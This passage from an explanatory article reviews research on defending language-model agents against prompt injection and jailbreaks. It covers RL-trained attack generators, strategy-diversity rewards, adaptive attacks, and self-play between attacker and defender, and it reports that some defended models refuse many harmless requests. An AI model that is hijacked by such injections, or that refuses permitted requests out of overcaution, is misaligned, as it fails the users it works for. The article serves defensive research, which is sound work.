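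They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on each copy, using 40 new tasks, and recorded the success rate of whichever attack worked best. It was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the other. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the agent imitates what it did on the same task without an injection:

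| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. But each task accounts for 2.5 points, so every gap except the first is just one or two tasks, and even the first is only 19 tasks against 11. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore apply to known weak spots and would probably be lower in ordinary use.

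Differences in ability may also explain part of the largest gap, because an agent that does less gives an attacker fewer opportunities to hijack it. On 97 tasks without any attack, the original Qwen3-4B completed 60, the copy trained with reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks completed 59, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's completed 53. The low rates for imitation on Llama-3.1-8B came with a much larger loss of ability, as the share of clean tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to about 16%.

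The experiment shows that breaking twice as many practice tasks did not guarantee a better defence, but it doesn't establish that larger collections are worse.

### A reward for new strategies

He and colleagues think the attack tools had narrowed to a few strategies. Reinforcement learning normally gives an attacker the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but their measures respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick and remain vulnerable to others.

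He and colleagues built their own system, PIPETTE, to reward differences in strategy. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, then looks for a small set of strategies that can account for all of them:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

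Here X contains the descriptions, D the strategies, and Γ the amount of each strategy in each description. The first term measures how badly the strategies reproduce the descriptions. The second is a Lasso-style penalty that favours explaining each description with only a few strategies.

When the attack tool writes a new injection, another language model rates how completely the known strategies explain it. The system converts the rating to a score E between 0 and 1, and adds this bonus to the usual reward for success:

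$$\text{bonus}=\begin{cases}1-E & \text{if the injection succeeds}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A successful injection that only rewords a known trick has an E near 1 and earns almost no bonus, while one that uses a new strategy earns a bonus near 1. Nonsense earns nothing, even if it is new, because it doesn't work. The system updates its set of strategies at regular intervals and keeps the old ones, so the tool can't earn the bonus again by returning to an earlier trick.

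With this bonus, the tool broke 70.5% of the practice tasks for Qwen3-4B and collected 8,299 injections, more than either of the others. Training on these injections gave the best defence in all four setups. For Qwen3-4B, the highest attack success rate was 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with imitation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 10.0% and 5.0%. A large collection can therefore be very useful if it is varied enough.

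To check for narrowing more directly, He and colleagues measured how well each collection's strategies explained a kind of attack that none of the tools had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This supports their explanation, but a language model assigned the scores and nobody compared them with human judgements. He and colleagues also don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

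### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack places prewritten text in front of the agent and doesn't change it. An adaptive attack observes what the agent does and revises the text. (Some researchers also use "adaptive" for an attacker who knows how the defence works. He and colleagues' attackers revised their text by trial and error, without instructions tailored to PIPETTE.)

Success against static attacks can be misleading. On a model called Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier defence, SecOPD, and PIPETTE were practically equal against static attacks, which succeeded 0.52% and 0.48% of the time on average. Under the stronger of two adaptive searches, which could make up to 248 attempts per task, the rates were 30% and 5%. These are the results of that search on the same 40 tasks as before:

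| Model | Without added defence | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | | 10.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B had already learned in its original training to give some sources of instructions priority over others, so its 92.5% includes that defence.

PIPETTE did this with little loss of utility. After the full training, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 clean tasks, three more than before, and its average utility under static attack rose from 44.5% to 57.9%. But the larger Qwen3.6-27B's utility under the stronger adaptive search fell from 97.5% to 90.0%.

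How PIPETTE trains the agent seems to matter, as well as which attacks it trains on. A common method rewards a run only at the end, with 1 if the agent completed the user's task safely and 0 otherwise. A hijacked run and an unfinished one both get 0, so the agent can't tell from the reward which mistake it made. PIPETTE also teaches the agent to check, before acting, whether the latest text contains an instruction and whether its planned action serves the user's request.

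In addition, the training scores each token that the agent writes:

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{told to follow it})}$$

If a token has a probability of 60% under the first instruction and 10% under the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. A token that belongs to the attacker's task gets a negative score. Training can therefore discourage the hijacked steps while keeping those the user's task requires. Against one kind of static attack on Qwen3-4B, training with only the final reward gave 45.5% utility under attack and a 3.6% attack success rate. Adding the checks and token scores raised utility to 58.1% and lowered the attack success rate to 1.4%.

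A better attacker might still do much more damage. In their tests, He and colleagues used a small, 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite the injections and allowed at most about 250 attempts per task. PIPETTE also makes only one pass, collecting attacks on the original agent and then training the agent on them, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent. A second round might be hard to start, He and colleagues suggest, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets too few rewards to learn from.

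### Training both sides together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied what goes wrong when only the attacker or only the defender adapts, using harmful requests from users instead of injections. In their system, Self-RedTeam, one language model alternates between disguising harmful requests and responding to them safely, and learns from both roles.

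For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed defender and a defender against a fixed set of attacks, and both overfitted. The attacker converged on a few patterns, such as turning requests on unrelated subjects into ones about disinformation campaigns. The attacks from Self-RedTeam were 21.8% more varied, by a measure that compares meanings as well as words. The defender soon resisted nearly all the attacks it was trained on, but it gave harmful answers to 43.2% of harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a separate test set, compared with 24.0% for Self-RedTeam.

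Some of Self-RedTeam's advantage may come from extra caution. It answered 80.6% of harmless requests that had been made to look suspicious, while the defender trained on fixed attacks answered 89.4%. A version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning before each move gave harmful answers 6.2% of the time, but answered 47.0% of the harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the game. The defender receives a reward between −1 and 1, which the attacker tries to minimise, and a refusal counts as 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The defender could always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least 0. If any prompt gave the defender a negative reward, the attacker would do better by sending only that prompt, so no such prompt exists. Every response is therefore safe according to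 the reward model.

Real training may never reach an equilibrium, as the Go programs showed, and the model that assigns the rewards can be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't require the defender to be useful, because a model that refused everything would satisfy it.

CoER applies joint training to injections. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker and an agent against each other, and kept earlier versions of both as extra opponents so that the agent wouldn't forget how to resist old attacks. They compared several stages and alternatives:

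| Training of the agent | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tasks completed safely under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Against fixed attacks | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Together with the attacker, current versions only | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Together with the attacker, including earlier versions | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of stronger models | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

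Training against fixed attacks worked much better on fixed attacks than on adaptive ones. Joint training narrowed the gap a little, but most of the improvement came from the last step, in which the trained attackers targeted two stronger models and the agent learned to imitate the runs where those models completed the user's task safely. Joint training still contributed. In comparisons with the same stronger models and the same amount of data, both the jointly trained agent and the trained attackers' attacks helped.

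The adaptive attacker in these tests could revise its injections during a task, but Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain it against each agent. The 0.2% figure can therefore be doubted for the same reason as GPT-5.6's 0.05%.

### Choosing which failures to train on

PIPETTE rewards an attacker for finding new kinds of failure, but new failures aren't always useful to train on. *Learning What to Fail On*, from August 2026, measures usefulness directly. Its models are classifiers, not agents, and they predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

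The system collects sentences that the classifier gets wrong and keeps those for which three language models agree on the right answer. It then groups similar failures, such as mistakes about negation or numbers. A small network, the curator, chooses which groups to use for the next round of training. After that round, the curator receives a reward based on three measurements:

$$\text{reward}=\text{gain on hard examples}-\beta_1\cdot\text{loss on ordinary examples}-\beta_2\cdot\text{amount of data used}$$

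The weights β₁ and β₂ set the curator's penalties for forgetting and extra data. Over several rounds, the curator learns which kinds of failure are worth including.

On SNLI, a standard test of this task, the classifier's accuracy was 88.48% before the additional training. It rose to 89.70% with groups chosen at random, 91.02% with the groups that caused the largest errors, and 92.60% with the curator's choices. Retraining the classifier separately on each group to see which helped most raised accuracy to 93.40%, but this method is impractical. Choosing groups by their errors thus worked better than choosing at random but not as well as using the curator, possibly because some of the largest errors were repetitive or came from unclear examples.

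An agent's developers could use a similar curator to choose which kinds of injection to train on. They would need to measure the agent's gains on a varied set of attacks, because a curator gets no reward for preventing failures that its validation examples don't include.
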